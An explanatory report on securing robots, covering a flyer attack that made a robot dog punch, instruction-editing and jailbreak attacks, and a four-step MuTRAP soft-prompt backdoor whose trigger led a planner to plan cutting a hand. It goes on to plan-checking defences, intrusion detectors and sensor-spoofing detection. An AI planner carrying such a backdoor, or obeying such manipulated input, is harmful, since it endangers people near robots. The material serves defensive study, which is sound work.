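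VicOne, the security firm that helped build the public database of robot flaws, demonstrated such an attack at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (June 2026), VicOne trained a robot dog to adopt a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had words about combat stances and hostility in large bold type, and the dog threw a punch.

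VicOne is a vendor, and it trained the model that it fooled in this demonstration. The report gives no success rate and does not mention a test with a harmless flyer, which would have shown whether the dog responded to the words or only to losing sight of the picture. The weakness is still plausible. On the inspection robot, a false notice beside a leaking valve might cause a language model to report that staff had already dealt with the leak.

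Attackers can manipulate a robot by editing its owner's instructions. *SABER* (2026) describes an AI agent that makes small changes to a robot's written instructions without access to the robot's model. Across several vision-language-action models, these edits reduced task success by 20.6% on average, made the robots take 55% more actions and increased violations of safety constraints by 33%. Someone who can talk to the robot directly can also try a jailbreak, which means wording a request to get around the language model's safety rules. ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes this kind of attack.

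### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and sets off later with a chosen trigger. The model works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, planted backdoors in language models that plan household tasks. The work was shared at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*. It exploits a common way of adapting a large language model to a particular job. The main model stays unchanged on a central server, and engineers train only a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that the robot sends along with each request. The attack never touches the main model:

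1. The attacker searches for trigger words that are especially good at producing the harmful plan. The search uses gradients, as the search for an adversarial image does.
2. The attacker adds these words to some of the training examples, about 10% for each trigger in most tests, and replaces the correct plans with harmful ones.
3. Training then adjusts the soft prompt to reduce two errors at once. It learns to produce correct plans for normal requests and harmful plans for requests that contain a trigger.
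4. The owner installs the soft prompt, and the robot behaves normally until someone includes a trigger in a request.

The team tested seven language models with two triggers each. The triggers produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4% for avoiding harmful steps, and on average they succeeded at six simulated household tasks slightly more often than models without a backdoor. Results for single tasks varied widely in both directions, so an owner could not easily have used them to spot the tampering.

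Optimising the triggers mattered most when the attacker wanted many of them. With ten triggers chosen by hand or at random, an unrelated word could set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon have exposed the backdoor. Optimising the ten triggers reduced this rate to at most 2.5%.

The researchers also ran the attack on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. They asked it to serve an apple and added the made-up word "herical". The planner produced a plan to put the apple on a chopping board, pick up a knife and cut a hand. The knife and hand were toys. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) gives the trigger in the physical test as "CF", so the team may have used more than one. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the researchers measured the high success rates by checking written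 plans.

This attacker needs access at two times. During training, they must supply the data or control the tuning of the soft prompt. Later, they or somebody they have misled must get the trigger into a request. Patel quotes one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, as saying that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may rely on a third party. For the inspection robot, the third party could be a contractor who adapts a planner to the site. The robot's maker might then sign the result and send it out as a genuine update.

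The seven models are small, with at most about eight billion parameters each, and the team could not test proprietary models. All the tasks were household chores, so the success rates may differ in industry.

### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

Some of the same researchers proposed a defence that checks for harmful plans, whatever caused them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the plan. It first removes every object that the plan does not involve from the description of the surroundings. The judge then decides whether each action in turn is malicious, given what has already happened. If the action is not malicious, the language model updates the description. This lets PROTEA connect steps that look harmless on their own, such as putting somebody's medicine in a cardboard box and then throwing the box away.

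To test PROTEA, researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours into 750 harmless household plans. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hardest.

When a judge simply read each plan as a whole, at least 90% of its alarms were correct for all six models tested. Recall, the share of harmful plans that it caught, ranged from 50.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 95.5% for xAI's Grok-3-mini. PROTEA's step-by-step method substantially improved recall for the three weakest judges, including on the hardest plans. For the three strongest, it mainly added false alarms:

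| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

Altaweel and colleagues found that these models became too cautious when they were given one action at a time. They flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away, or for discarding clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The team therefore recommends whole-plan checking as an option for models that reason step by step, and PROTEA or the object filter alone for those that do not. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may perform differently.

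Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where harmful plans would be much rarer than in the test data. The team also tested PROTEA on harmful steps they inserted themselves, and did not report results for plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP. MuTRAP's knife attack should be one of the easier kinds to catch, since its harmful steps are explicit and close together.

PROTEA also depends on an accurate description of the surroundings and a judge that nobody has tampered with. If a patch hides a person from the camera, the judge may approve a movement that hits them. PROTEA needs a written list of actions to check, and a vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements may not provide one.

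## Building an intrusion detector from network and software data

An intruder with a valid password or certificate can get past a robot's access controls, but usually changes something that a computer can record, such as the number of messages on a topic or the number of running programs. To build a detector for such changes, engineers choose what to record, collect normal and attack data, select features, choose a model, set the alarm threshold, and then measure how quickly the detector responds.

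### Choosing what to record

Network packets show floods, scans and connections to new addresses. Operating system data shows what an attack does to memory, storage and running programs, even if the attacker came in through a socket. ROS 2 messages show which nodes publish to which topics, so they are the most direct evidence of a forged velocity command.

Puccetti and colleagues recorded data from all three layers (the network, Linux and ROS 2) for ROSPaCe, their labelled ROS 2 dataset. A packet recorder supplied 452 features. Every 200 milliseconds, another program read 25 figures from Linux, such as free memory and open network connections, and a ROS 2 node recorded five details of the messages, including their source and the number of publishers on each topic.

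Recording ROS 2 messages can disturb the robot. A program normally has to subscribe to a topic to read it, and the publisher then sends it a separate copy of every message. If a camera publishes ten 1 MB images a second, a monitor on another computer adds 10 MB a second to the network. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors raised discovery traffic, the messages nodes use to find one another, to as much as 2.6 times normal. On a link that was already full, the intended receiver lost 38.5% of its messages, so a badly placed detector can do the same harm as a flooding attack.

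The team's own tool copies packets as they pass through the network interface and works out the topics from them. With this tool, the receiver lost no messages. However, the tool has to read DDS traffic, and SROS2 encryption can hide much of it. An owner who encrypts ROS 2 messages must either give the monitor its own certificate and accept the extra traffic, or rely on operating-system data and the timing and size of packets.

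### Collecting normal and attack data

Normal data should cover everything the robot ordinarily does. For the inspection robot, that includes patrols over every surface on the site, charging, software updates, maintenance and manual driving. Sabouri points out that a four-legged robot's network traffic changes with its gait, load, terrain and operating mode, and that no public intrusion dataset covers such robots.

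The best data on normal behavior come from the working system. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) trained its detector on traffic from a high-voltage substation in Spain. It took its attack examples from a separate public dataset because substations usually have recordings of normal traffic only.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) instead used a program on the monitored device to generate seven common kinds of traffic, such as web requests and clock synchronisation. The recording filtered out remote maintenance sessions. If the finished detector used the same filter, it would miss an intruder who logged in through one.

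To collect attack data, engineers attack their own system on an isolated network. Puccetti and colleagues automated the process:

1. Leave the system running normally for 30 seconds.
2. Run one attack for up to 60 seconds.
3. Wait 10 seconds for the system to recover, restart it if it has crashed, and discard the data from this period.
4. Repeat 400 times for each attack.

The attacker's computer logged when each attack began and ended, and the team used those times to label the data. An attack may run for some time before it has any visible effect, so even a perfect detector could not recognise every data point labelled as an attack.

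Attacks account for 78% of the data points in ROSPaCe. The system under attack was a server that monitors tram carriages, with no legs or wheels to control. The attacker used a laptop on the same wired network to run six attacks:

- two floods of network traffic;
- a general network scan, which identifies the server's operating system;
- a ROS 2 reconnaissance attack, which lists the running nodes;
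- a malformed message that crashes a ROS 2 node;
- a reflection attack, which redirects a node to a malicious server that then swamps it with traffic.

None of the attacks in ROSPaCe forges a command, so a detector cannot learn from it to recognise the forged velocity commands that rank second among the threats to the inspection robot. *ROSIDS23* (Değirmenci, Kırca and colleagues, 2023) does include forged messages, recorded on a real robot arm in a laboratory.

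| | ROSPaCe | ROSIDS23 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Video server for tram carriages | Robot arm and its controller |
| Software | ROS 2 | ROS 1 |
| Layers recorded | Packets, operating system, ROS 2 messages | Packets |
| Attacks | Two floods, two kinds of reconnaissance, node crash, reflection | Flood, forged messages, eavesdropping, flood of false subscriptions |
| Size | 30.2 million data points | 136,681 traffic records |
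| Share from attacks | 78% | 54% |

ROSIDS23 has two drawbacks for the inspection robot. The dataset contains ROS 1 traffic, which differs from ROS 2 traffic because ROS 1 relies on a central program, the Master, to connect its nodes. Its forged messages also came in large volumes, so a detector trained on them might miss an intruder who sends a single "forward" command near a ledge.

### Selecting features

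A robot can send thousands of packets a second, so engineers often group them into flows and calculate statistics for each flow, such as the number of packets, their average size and the gaps between them. A flow is all the packets between the same two programs on the same two computers. CICFlowMeter, a common tool, calculates about 80 such statistics for each flow. Değirmenci and colleagues used it for ROSIDS23.

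In *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues (2026) averaged these features over all the flows in each time window, so their detector checked one list of 80 numbers per window. Averaging saves computing time but can hide an attack that uses few flows. If one flow in a hundred is malicious, it changes each average by only a hundredth of the difference between its value and the average of the others. The team therefore also calculated separate averages for each sender.

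Every attack in ROSPaCe came from the same laptop and followed about 30 seconds of normal operation, so a model could score well by learning the laptop's address or the time since the last attack. It would then fail against an attacker with a different laptop. Puccetti and colleagues removed features that identify the sender or receiver and produced a version of the data with sequences of random length. They also used a tree model to rank the packet features and kept the 30 most useful, along with the 30 features from Linux and ROS 2.

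It also helps to know what the robot is doing. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, defined a drone's normal states, such as idle, take-off, mission and landing, and listed the events that move it between them. A command to disarm the motors is normal on the ground but suspicious in flight. On the inspection robot, a stream of driving commands is normal while an operator is steering but suspicious while the robot is charging.

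### Choosing a model

Besides fixed rules, engineers commonly use four kinds of learned detector:

- **Tree ensembles** combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. XGBoost, a popular version, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.
- **One-class models** learn the boundary of normal data and flag anything outside it. An isolation forest can do a similar job. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features, and gives a high score to any data point that ends up alone after only a few splits.
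- **Autoencoders** are neural networks that compress a list of features and then rebuild it. After training on normal data, they usually rebuild unfamiliar data badly, and the size of the error serves as the score.
- **Sequence models** read data points in order. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network carries information forward from earlier data points, so it can flag a series of messages that each look normal.

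| Kind | Labels needed | Computing cost | Ability to catch new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | None, but an expert must write the rules | Very low | Only if the attack breaks a rule |
| Tree ensembles | Normal and attack | Low to moderate | Poor if the attack looks unlike the training examples |
| One-class models and isolation forests | Normal only; isolation forests can also use unlabelled data if attacks are rare | Low | Good if the attack changes the features |
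| Autoencoders | Normal only | Moderate | Good if the attack changes the features |
| Sequence models | Usually normal and attack | High | Varies with the training data |

Rules can be very precise and still miss nearly all malicious traffic. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) tested the scripted rules of the network monitor Zeek on recorded traffic from a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). Every alarm was correct, but the rules missed 97.8% of the malicious flows. Rules are still the best choice for events that should never happen, such as an unknown node publishing to the velocity topic.

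Labels made a large difference to detection on ROSPaCe. XGBoost, trained with labels, flagged 99.7% of attack data points, while an isolation forest, trained without them, flagged 89.5%. Puccetti and colleagues report false positive rates of 0.18% and 5.7%, but their formula measures the share of alarms that are false. The usual measure is the share of normal data that is flagged, which is about 0.6% for XGBoost and 20% for the isolation forest, too high for the isolation forest to be usable on a patrol.

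This comparison favours XGBoost because it was tested on the same six attacks it was trained on. To estimate how well a model would detect a new attack, engineers can leave one kind of attack out of the training data and then test the model on that kind.

Detection methods that learn from unlabelled data depend heavily on their features. An earlier isolation forest at Ericsson, the telecoms company where Wu and colleagues did their work, used only packet counts and reached 73.6% accuracy, against 96.1% for a simple statistical method. Wu and colleagues' isolation forest used 80 features and outperformed the statistical method. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.965. The traffic came from simulated floods on an ordinary network, not from a robot.

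The way a detector's parts communicate can also affect its speed and detection quality. Wu and colleagues split their detector into separate programs and connected them in two ways. Direct calls added less than 2 milliseconds per window and hardly affected accuracy. A message queue added about 27 milliseconds and lowered detection quality by roughly nine percentage points.

### Borrowing attack labels from another system

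A robot's owner may have plenty of recordings but no labelled attacks. Boone and Afghah (2025), in *Securing Swarms*, tried to fill that gap with labels from a different system. Their labelled data came from the network of an industrial test rig that monitors a water tank, and they treated ROSPaCe as unlabelled. The method works as follows:

1. Two neural networks, one for each dataset, turn every run of 25 consecutive data points into a list of 512 numbers.
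2. For the water tank, training moves lists with the same label closer together and lists with different labels further apart.
3. For ROSPaCe, which has no labels in this experiment, training moves lists closer together if they were recorded at nearly the same time.
4. A third network learns to tell which dataset a list came from. Training adjusts the first two networks to make that harder, so that attacks on both systems end up with similar lists.
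5. A clustering program divides the lists into two groups, normal and attack.

The method reached 87.9% accuracy on ROSPaCe. Boone and Afghah compared it with standard anomaly detectors, including a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal data as a set of overlapping bell curves, and a lightweight detector called LODA:

| Detector | Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
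| Boone and Afghah's method | Labelled water-tank data, unlabelled ROSPaCe data | 87.9% | 88.8% | 95.4% |
| Gaussian mixture model | Normal ROSPaCe data | 94.67% | 94.67% | 100% |
| LODA | Normal ROSPaCe data | 88.8% | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| LODA | Mixed ROSPaCe data | 14.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

The Gaussian mixture model's scores, which appear to be the best, are the ones a detector would get by flagging every data point as an attack. In a test with 9,467 attack data points and 533 normal ones, such a detector would catch every attack, so its recall would be 100%. Of its 10,000 alarms, 9,467 would be correct, so its precision would be 94.67%. Its accuracy would be the same, because every decision it makes is an alarm. When recall is 100%, accuracy and precision can be equal and below 100% only if the detector flags every normal data point.

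These figures also suggest that attacks made up about 95% of the data in that test. Boone and Afghah's own figures are consistent with a share of about 73%, so the accuracies in the table are not directly comparable. Their method seems to have flagged about a third of normal data as attacks, which is far too much for a working robot. LODA, trained on normal ROSPaCe data, flagged about a tenth.

LODA failed when its training data included attacks, because anomaly detectors assume that attacks are rare. When most of the training data come from attacks, normal operation looks like the anomaly. Boone and Afghah's method avoids this problem, so it may help an owner who cannot be sure that a recording is free of attacks. An owner with a few days of trustworthy recordings would probably do better training a simple detector on them.

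### Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

Attacks fill most of ROSPaCe, but on a working robot they might fill a few seconds a year. The share of data that belongs to attacks, called the base rate, has a large effect on precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this formula to a detector with 99% recall that checks one window a second, day and night:

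| Base rate | False positive rate | Precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1% | 99.7% | 190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 864 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 50% | 1 |

The same detector can therefore look almost perfect on a dataset and be useless in practice. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an operator has to search through 864 false alarms a day for less than one attack window.

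Published detectors are in this range. One of the learned detectors Sabouri lists, designed for ROS 2 traffic, has an accuracy of 97.1% and a false positive rate of 1.8%, which would mean about 1,560 false alarms a day.

An engineer can start from the number of false alarms that staff will tolerate. If they will investigate one a day, a detector that makes a decision every second needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 86,400. The engineer runs the detector on recordings of normal operation that were not used to train it, and raises the alarm threshold until the false positive rate falls to that limit. This takes many days of recordings, because a single day would contain only about one false alarm, too few to estimate the rate. Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more attacks, so engineers look for other ways to reduce false alarms.

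### Grouping alarms and combining detectors

If unusual traffic lasts for a minute, a detector that checks one window of data per second may raise 60 alarms. Software can merge these alarms into a single incident with a start time, an end time and a list of the features that changed. The operator then has far fewer messages to read, although the detector is no more accurate.

Another kind of grouping does remove false alarms. The system alerts the operator only when several recent windows look suspicious, for example three of the last five. If false alarms occur independently in 1% of windows, this happens by chance less than once a day, compared with 864 single alarms. During a long attack, a detector with 99% recall would still almost always flag at least three of five windows.

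The three-out-of-five rule delays an alarm by about three seconds, during which a robot walking at 1.3 m/s covers nearly four metres. It may also miss very short attacks. The node crashes in ROSPaCe lasted about one second on average, so most might never fill three windows. In practice, false alarms are also not independent. If deep gravel makes the traffic unusual for a minute, the rule will still raise an alarm.

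Engineers can also combine detectors. If two independent detectors each have 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, raising an alarm only when both agree cuts the false positive rate to 0.01%, or about nine false alarms a day, and lowers recall to 98%. Raising an alarm when either one detects an attack increases recall to 99.99% but produces nearly twice as many false alarms as a single detector.

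*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* reports that its fast detector alone wrongly flagged 6.61% of harmless traffic, but that none of the same traffic was wrongly blocked after a second, learned detector checked the results. Two detectors that read the same packets may make the same mistakes, so combining data from different layers is better. On the inspection robot, a burst of packets might count as an attack only if processor load or the list of ROS 2 publishers also changes. A rule against unknown publishers on the velocity topic should raise an alarm by itself, because waiting for a second detector could let the robot walk off a ledge.

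### Measuring the delay

Engineers measure detection delay from the start of an attack to the first correct alarm. Puccetti and colleagues did this with XGBoost, using whole attacks that were not in its training data and a strict limit on false alarms. The averages cover only the attacks that XGBoost caught:

| Attack | Name in ROSPaCe | Attacks caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of IPv6 traffic | Flooding Nmap | 8 of 8 | 0.18 s |
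| Network scan | Nmap discovery | 160 of 162 | 6.74 s |
| Flood of connection requests | Flooding Meta | 65 of 105 | 13.08 s |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | ROS2 reconnaissance | 5 of 78 | 5.63 s |
| ROS 2 node crash | ROS2 node crashing | 3 of 40 | 0.05 s |
| ROS 2 reflection | ROS2 reflection | 2 of 78 | 20.10 s |

A robot walking at 1.3 m/s would cover less than 25 cm in 0.18 seconds, so that delay would be short enough to protect it. It would cover 17 metres during the average delay for the flood of connection requests. A delay of 6.74 seconds is less worrying for a network scan, because a scan only gathers information for a later attack.

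XGBoost did poorly on the three ROS 2 attacks, catching only 10 of 196 cases, and the very short average delay for node crashes comes from just three cases. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the effects of these attacks vary too much from one occasion to the next for the model to learn them. The attacks also left few examples because they often crashed the system and sometimes the monitors too. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a node stops responding might catch more crashes, but it could not tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

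XGBoost caught 243 of the 471 attacks, or 52%, although it had flagged 99.7% of attack data points in the earlier test. One reason for the gap is that an average IPv6 flood contains about 399,000 data points and an average node crash only 51, so a model can miss every crash with almost no effect on its recall. The earlier test also shuffled the data, which put data points from the same attack into both the training and test sets.

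Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, argue that engineers should count how many attacks a detector catches rather than how many data points, because one correct alarm is enough to start a response. They compared five models on ROSPaCe with a looser limit on false alarms. XGBoost, a tree ensemble, caught 50% of attacks, and an LSTM combined with a convolutional network, which picks out short patterns, caught 49%. Another tree ensemble caught 39%, a plain LSTM caught 34%, and an isolation forest caught the fewest.

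The plain LSTM flagged only about 3% of the data points in the IPv6 floods, but it flagged at least one in every flood. Its detection rate therefore depends on whether it is measured per data point or per flood.

Allowing more false alarms usually shortened the delay. In some cases the average delay rose because the detector caught attacks it had previously missed, but caught them late. Puccetti and Ceccarelli therefore recommend testing several limits on false alarms and recording the delay and the share of attacks caught at each one. The engineer can then choose the limit that suits the site. On ROSPaCe, the combined LSTM generally responded sooner than XGBoost, so it may suit a robot that has to stop quickly.

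### Tests on real robots in 2026

Tufekci and Tunc ran an LSTM detector on a physical drone's onboard computer to check incoming commands and sensor data. They chose an LSTM because it can follow a sequence with less data and computing power than transformers, the models behind most chatbots. The detector recognised satellite spoofing, altered commands, replayed commands and flooding attacks with 98% accuracy. It can also block a suspicious command and send the drone home.

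This is stronger evidence than a test on recordings alone, because it shows that a sequence model can run on a small robot in real time. However, accuracy does not measure how many errors were false alarms. If a detector checked one window a second and was wrong about 2% of them, it would make more than 1,700 errors a day. The team also trained the detector on attacks against its own custom-built drone, and a different machine would produce different data.

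Another 2026 study, *Data-Driven Detection of Stealthy IA Attacks in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two detectors on a real two-joint robot, using measurements of its motion instead of its network traffic. Neither machine had to balance on legs. As of February 2026, Sabouri had found no learned intrusion detector validated on a four-legged robot, so the inspection robot's owner would have to record its normal traffic and test any detector on the robot itself.

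## Detecting attacks from the robot's sensors and motion

A false satellite signal can leave a robot's network traffic looking normal, because the receiver reports the wrong position in an ordinary message. The error can still show up as movement that the robot's weight and motors don't allow. At 1.3 m/s, the inspection robot moves 26 cm between GNSS readings if the receiver reports five times a second. If the reported position jumps three metres between readings, the new reading is wrong, even if it arrives encrypted and with a valid certificate. The cause may be an attack or a satellite signal reflecting off a steel tank.

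Akowuah and Kong call this kind of rule a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the machine obeys physical laws. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) applied the idea to a small wheeled robot and detected attacks on its sensors and motors with negligible delay.

### From a motion model to an alarm

Most detectors of this kind work in four steps:

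1. Build a model that predicts how the robot will move after each command.
2. Subtract the predicted reading from the actual one to get the residual.
3. Add up the residuals over time, because one large residual may only mean that a foot slipped.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Engineers usually know the form of the equations for the first step. In the simplest one, the new position equals the old position plus speed multiplied by time. A car's equations also include its steering angle and the positions of its axles. Engineers find unknown values, such as the thrust of a propeller, through a process called system identification. They record commands and readings on normal trips, then have a program search for the values that make the predictions best match the recorded readings.

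A common method for the last two steps is the cumulative sum test. It keeps a running total, S, and updates it with each reading:

S becomes max(0, S + |r| − b), with an alarm when S exceeds T

Here |r| is the size of the residual, b is an allowance for ordinary error, and T is the alarm threshold. Suppose the inspection robot gets five GNSS readings a second, b is 0.5 m and T is 5 m:

| Reading | Time | S if the residual stays at 2 m | S if the residual stays at 0.5 m |
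|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 1.5 m | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 3.0 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 4.5 m | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 s | 6.0 m (alarm) | 0 |

The detector catches the larger attack in 0.8 seconds but never the smaller one, however long it lasts. A steady 0.5-metre residual also moved the robot 15 metres off its path in the earlier GNSS spoofing example.

Lowering b to 0.25 m would catch that attack on the 21st reading, after 4.2 seconds. But GNSS readings are noisy. If ordinary residuals average 0.32 m, S would tend to rise even without an attack, causing a false alarm roughly every 14 seconds. With b at 0.5 m, S tends to fall back to zero when there is only ordinary noise. The engineer can therefore lower b safely only by making the predictions or the sensor more accurate.

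An alarm after 0.8 seconds may be fast enough for a position error, but not for a loss of balance. Sabouri rates four-legged robots' tolerance of sensor attacks as very low, meaning that corrupted data can destabilise them in less than 50 milliseconds, compared with more than 500 for wheeled robots. A detector that needs four IMU readings would take 40 milliseconds at 100 readings a second, and 10 milliseconds at 400.

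### Control invariants

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for drones and wheeled rovers that engineers can add without the control software's source code. The detector's rules are called control invariants because they combine the vehicle's physics with its control algorithm. For example, the detector predicts how a drone of a certain weight should respond to a command to turn 30 degrees.

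The team recorded 20 missions per vehicle to build each model, although for one drone the predictions stopped improving after about five. They then added a check to the control loop. It averages the squared prediction errors over a window of a few seconds and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. For one drone, the threshold corresponded to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees in its sideways tilt.

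Choi and colleagues tested the detector on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. It raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle and caught every attack, in 0.2 seconds on average. It slowed the control software by less than 2.3%. In individual tests on real vehicles, it took 0.6 seconds to detect false GNSS data on a rover and 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted control setting on a drone.

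These results probably overstate how well the detector works, because the attacks were large. In one test of different attack strengths, even the 10% setting replaced the drone's tilt with random values of up to 36 degrees. The team also inserted the false data in software, without a radio or loudspeaker.

Each model fits only one combination of machine and control software. When the team applied one drone's model to the same drone running different control software, it made large prediction errors. The inspection robot's owner might therefore have to rebuild the model after a major update to the walking controller.

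### SAVIOR

Choi and colleagues used linear equations, in which doubling a command doubles the response. Drones do not respond that simply, so the predictions contain errors, and the threshold must be high enough to tolerate them. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) used the more accurate nonlinear equations that engineers already had for drones and cars. It also replaced the fixed window with the cumulative sum test. A fixed window resets its total to zero every few seconds, which lets an attacker spread the false data across several windows.

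On a drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks on the gyroscope with a false positive rate below 2%. A linear detector with a three-second window, based on Choi and colleagues' design, had a false positive rate of about 40% when its threshold was low enough to catch nearly all the attacks. Choi and colleagues had reported no false alarms, but detecting weaker attacks requires a lower threshold, which may explain much of the difference. Even a 2% rate would be too high for a robot that works all day.

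SAVIOR detected false GNSS data on the drone after 0.2 seconds. On a small self-driving car, the detector took 0.1 seconds to detect a forged camera image that shifted the apparent position of the lane by half a metre. A malicious program had published the image to the camera's ROS topic, which shows that checking a robot's motion can also expose some attacks made through its software. SAVIOR used about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and 2.3% of the car's.

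Neither detector includes equations for legged motion. A walking robot's feet repeatedly strike the ground and sometimes slip, so its motion is harder to predict than that of a car or drone.

### Predictors that learn from data

A neural network can learn to predict a robot's motion when nobody has suitable equations. Engineers train it on normal walks to predict the next reading from recent commands and readings, then use the residuals as before.

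Quinonez and colleagues advise against using a neural network for machines with well-known equations of motion, because the network may learn movements that the real machine cannot make, and because it is hard to work out why it raised an alarm. The second objection also applies to the inspection robot, whose operator needs to know which sensor to distrust.

A learned detector may also miss something a person would notice at once. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four published detectors on data from water treatment and distribution systems. One predicted a pressure sensor's next reading from its previous 20 and applied a cumulative sum test to the errors. Erba and Tippenhauer replaced the sensor's readings during attacks with its average value, so that it appeared stuck. Recall fell from 28% to zero. The detector predicted that a constant signal would stay constant,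 so the errors almost disappeared.

That detector was weak to begin with, but constant signals also reduced the recall of two others, from 63% to 6% and from 47% to 0.05%. The fourth, which compared three sensors with one another and with their own readings from 100 time steps earlier, still caught every attack. When the researchers retrained it without either kind of comparison, a constant signal reduced its recall to zero. Replaying old readings from all three sensors defeated even the full version.

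The same weakness could affect a robot if its detector predicts each GNSS position only from earlier ones. Giving the detector the motor commands would help, because a walking robot's position should change. A constant position is normal while the robot charges or photographs a gauge, so an attacker could freeze the signal then without being noticed. Replayed readings would usually contradict the robot's current movements, but they would be harder to detect if the robot walks the same route every morning. An attacker using a radio or loudspeaker has less control over the exact readings than the attackers in the study, who could rewrite the detector's data directly.

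In *The ML-based sensor data deception targeting cyber physical systems*, Kaloudi and Li (2025) reviewed the use of machine learning to falsify sensor data. They analysed 13 attack methods but only three defence methods.

### Checking the satellite signal itself

Besides calculating its position, a GNSS receiver measures signal properties that can reveal a spoofer before the robot drifts. Genuine signals come from satellites across the sky, so they arrive from different directions and vary in strength. A spoofer with one transmitter sends every false signal from the same place, often at higher power. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise these differences using labelled recordings of genuine and false signals. Useful features include each signal's strength, how quickly that strength changes, and the shift in the signal's frequency as the satellite and receiver move.

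Good training data for detecting false satellite signals are hard to collect. Broadcasting such signals is generally illegal, so engineers record attacks in shielded rooms or simulate them. The resulting data lack the reflections of an industrial site, where a steel tank can block signals from some satellites and reflect those from others. Blocked and reflected signals may make genuine signals look false. A classifier trained on one receiver may also fail on another.

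In 2026, Tufekci and Tunc reported their drone attack detector's accuracy across several kinds of attack combined, so the figure does not show how well the detector recognises satellite spoofing alone.

### Comparing independent sensors

In the earlier GNSS spoofing example, the residual stayed at 0.5 metres because the state estimator kept shifting its prediction towards the false readings. The detector can avoid this by comparing GNSS with a position that GNSS has not influenced, such as one from the LiDAR and the stored map. If the LiDAR position is correct, the gap starts at 0.5 metres and grows by 5 cm with each reading. With the same b and T, the cumulative sum test raises an alarm on the 15th reading, after three seconds, when the robot's estimated position is 75 cm wrong.

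Choi and colleagues' detector uses a similar idea. Its model runs separately from the vehicle's reported state during each window. At the end of the window, the detector resets the model to that state, including any error an attacker has introduced.

When two sensors disagree, a third may show which one is wrong. On a legged robot, the third could be the joint sensors, which measure how far the legs have carried it. Estimates from leg movement drift even without an attack, so engineers should compare the distance covered over a few seconds rather than over a whole patrol. An attack that changes the readings very slowly could still go undetected. The comparison also fails if the attacker can spoof the LiDAR at the same time.

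### Sensors that test for a spoofer

Because LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors send out their own signals, they can check whether someone else is transmitting. The sensor skips a pulse at a random moment but keeps receiving. No reflection should come back, so a pulse that arrives during that gap must have another source.

To escape detection, the attacker would have to notice the missing pulse and stop transmitting in time. A false object 15 metres away requires a pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, so the attacker would have less time than that to react. The test could also reveal the rapid stream of pulses that can hide real objects from newer LiDARs. It would not restore the hidden objects, but it would show that the robot's view was unreliable.

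However, each skipped pulse means one fewer measurement. Other robots' LiDARs can also produce stray pulses, so the detector should wait for several before raising an alarm, which slows detection.

GNSS receivers and IMUs do not emit a signal, but the robot can test them by moving. Choi and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could regularly change its control settings and make a few manoeuvres. An attacker who does not know the new settings would struggle to produce readings that match the movement. They did not test this idea. A walking robot would have to make these manoeuvres on flat ground and away from people.

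Many sensor defences remain at an early stage. Sabouri rates defences for robot perception at 3 to 5 on a scale of technical readiness, and protections for communication links at 7 to 9.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

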